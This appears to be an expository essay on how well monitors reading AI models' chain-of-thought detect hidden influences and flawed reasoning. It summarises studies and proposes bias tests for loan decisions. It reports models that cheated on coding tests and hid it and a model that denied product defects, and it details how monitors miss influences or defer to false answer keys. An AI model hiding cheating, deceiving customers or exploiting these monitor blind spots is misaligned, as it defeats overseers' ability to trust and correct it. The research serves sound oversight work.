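A monitor that reads only the final reply misses more than one that also reads the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. Young then searched the reasoning and the reply separately for words related to the hint.

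| Where the words appeared | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
| Reply only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

The results varied widely between models. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, but in 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The results also depended on the hint. When a professor endorsed the wrong answer, models usually mentioned this in both places, and only 2.4% of cases had the words in neither. For hints based on a visual pattern, that figure was about 38%, although there were only 186 such cases. A professor's opinion may be easier to put into words than a pattern.

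The 11.8% is a rough estimate of how much influence goes unmentioned. A model can pick the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, so some of these cases may involve no influence. A keyword search would also miss paraphrases. On the other hand, the keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Reasoning is also usually much longer than a reply, so it is more likely to contain a keyword.

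A clear mention of a factor in a model's reasoning is not necessarily an acknowledgment that it influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes only to describe them as irrelevant to the loan. Searching for a factor's name is therefore not enough to determine whether it mattered.

### When the model needs its reasoning

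On an easy question, a model can settle on an answer before it writes, and its text may then justify the answer without showing what influenced it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether the written reasoning reveals more of these influences on harder problems. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

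They removed one attribute at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought with and without it. If $p_1$ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and $p_0$ the rate without it, then

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced. If a model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, $R$ is 0.2. The true share may be higher, since the attribute may also have influenced answers that the model could have got right in another way.

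The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either one openly in its reasoning. These averages cover only patients for whom removing the attribute cut accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The model could not reach the diagnosis without reasoning, so it could not have been justifying a diagnosis it already had.

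The attributes also seem to have influenced the model's reasoning as it was being written. Bürger and colleagues took chains written without an attribute and added the attribute to the prompt once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

They offer three possible explanations, and the study does not decide between them:

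1. The attribute subtly biases the computation towards an answer. This is the closest to associative influence.
2. The model uses the attribute without mentioning it, for example by applying different normal ranges to men's and women's laboratory results. This would be an inference with an unstated premise, and quite possibly good medicine.
3. The model reasons explicitly about the attribute in its activations but leaves that reasoning out of the text.

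Stating in the prompt that the same normal ranges apply to everyone would test the second explanation. If sex still changed the diagnosis, unstated ranges would be an unlikely cause. Telling the other two explanations apart would require looking inside the model for intermediate results, as researchers did when DeepSeek V3 added atomic numbers while processing a row of dots.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the attribute itself. The results from the cases with scattered clues about the airline support this, though the monitor still missed about half of them.

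### Broken arguments with right answers

A monitor could also look for flaws in the argument instead of hidden influences. If association supplied the answer, the written argument may not hold up. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can spot such flaws in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

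Eight models acted as monitors. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on flawed and sound solutions) was 63.7% without the official answer and 79.6% with it. But a program that ignored the reasoning and only compared final answers with the official one would have scored 88.8%.

Giving monitors the official answer helped them catch solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, they caught about 52% without the official answer and 44% with it, a difference within the margin of error. They became more willing to accept solutions with right answers, whether sound or flawed, so their balanced accuracy on these solutions barely changed, from 58.6% to 59.7%. Most belief bias in people works the same way. It is reasonable to trust a reliable answer key, but doing so doesn't check the argument.

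Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors a false answer key. When the key matched a solution's own wrong answer, monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact first error without a key, it passed the solution when given the matching false key. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the argument.

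Without an answer key, the strongest monitor, Fable 5, caught 73% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. It did much better than the average monitor, but even Fable 5 usually accepted errors when a false answer key matched them.

The 24 flawed solutions with right answers are a small sample, and only two of them relied on the error to reach the answer. In one of the two, the question was whether fitting a mute lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which was right because the frequency falls too. Two cases are too few to estimate how often monitors miss this kind of error.

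### Training for monitorability

Developers might be able to train models to write more revealing reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. For a prompt $x$, they sample $n$ chains $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with their outputs. Output $o_i$ earns its chain the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

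where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain than after the others. Training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given chain, which makes it costly for the model to develop a private code.

The method partly repaired models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. One had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. After the new training, it cheated on 27% of problems instead of 86%, and a monitor caught 37% of its cheating, up from 1%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A customer-service model that had denied product defects in 56% of relevant conversations did so in 25% after the training, and the monitor caught 93% of these denials, up from 40%. A model without such damage also became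 easier to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

These gains may not extend to associative influence, because the reward concerns what the model will do and not why. Suppose a model writes two explanations for the same loan application. One stresses the debts and always leads to "reject", and the other stresses good credit and always leads to "approve". If each decision is a single token, both explanations earn

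$$\log 1 - \log\frac{1 + 0}{2} = \log 2$$

which is the maximum for two chains. Religion could have affected which explanation the model wrote, and the training would have no reason to bring that out.

One of the experiments included a biasing cue that pushed the model towards answer B on ethical questions. Training raised the share of reasoning chains containing a passage that clearly affected the answer from 24% to 32%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The model chose B about as often as before. Counting how often the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning would show whether training had made the cue's influence visible.

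### Checking one suspected influence

A bank that wants to know whether a sentence about religion affects a model's loan decisions could start with paired prompts, submitting each application with and without the sentence. This can reveal an effect that the model's reasoning never mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 2,500 applications, pairing majority with minority religions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a consideration.

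The significance level they report implies that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, around 260 of the 350 were due to chance. A single flipped decision is therefore poor evidence that religion affected the decision about that applicant. Bürger and colleagues explain that fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because even an irrelevant change to the prompt can lead the model to generate different text.

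The cost depends on the size of the effect. If a share $d$ of pairs flips and the approval rates differ by $\delta$, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

With $d = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.037$, the test requires about 800 pairs, or 1,600 responses. Testing many suspected influences requires more pairs for each one, because each test needs a stricter threshold. The method also misses any influence that nobody thinks to test.

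If the sentence has an effect, the bank could repeat the test with an invented religion in place of the real one, or with a sentence of the same length about a gardening club. If the effect disappears with the invented religion, it probably depended on what the model associates with the real one. If it remains with the gardening club, the cause may simply be the extra personal detail. Each version needs another full set of responses, and someone has to check that the new wording changes nothing else. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues tested for gender bias by changing names such as "Neil" to "Neila", which is also a much rarer name. Their automatic quality check discarded 42% of the influences they had planned to test.

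A reader could then check each step of the reasoning against the application. This catches invented facts, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and conclusions that don't follow. It could easily miss the influence of religion, because "the debts are too high" and "good credit outweighs the debts" are both reasonable on their own. Reading the paired explanations side by side makes the double standard easier to notice. The reader should do this before learning which decision the bank considers correct, because answer keys strongly swayed the physics monitors. Careful checking is also slow and uncertain. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

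With an open-weight model, the bank could also train a probe on the activations to check whether the model had largely decided before it wrote its reasons. The bank should compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the same text, because Li and colleagues found that such classifiers recovered the content of security reasoning about as well as probes did. Still, on HarmBench, before the extra training, Anwar and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 61% and 64% for two monitors that read the text.

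A probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights, so customers of most commercial models can't use one. A probe can also detect religion in the activations just because the prompt mentions it, even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does use it, the bank could remove the direction for religion and check whether the gap in approvals shrinks more than it does after removing random directions.

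Suppose the gap appears in the paired prompts, disappears with the invented religion and shrinks when the bank removes the direction, while every written step is supported. Then the model's representation of religion is affecting its decisions, and a monitor reading one application at a time would probably miss it. The cause could be an association with the religion, or an unstated inference that applicants from religious minorities face discrimination and deserve the benefit of the doubt. To help separate the two, the bank could add a statement that an independent review found no discrimination against any of the applicants. This should weaken an inference based on discrimination much more than a simple association.
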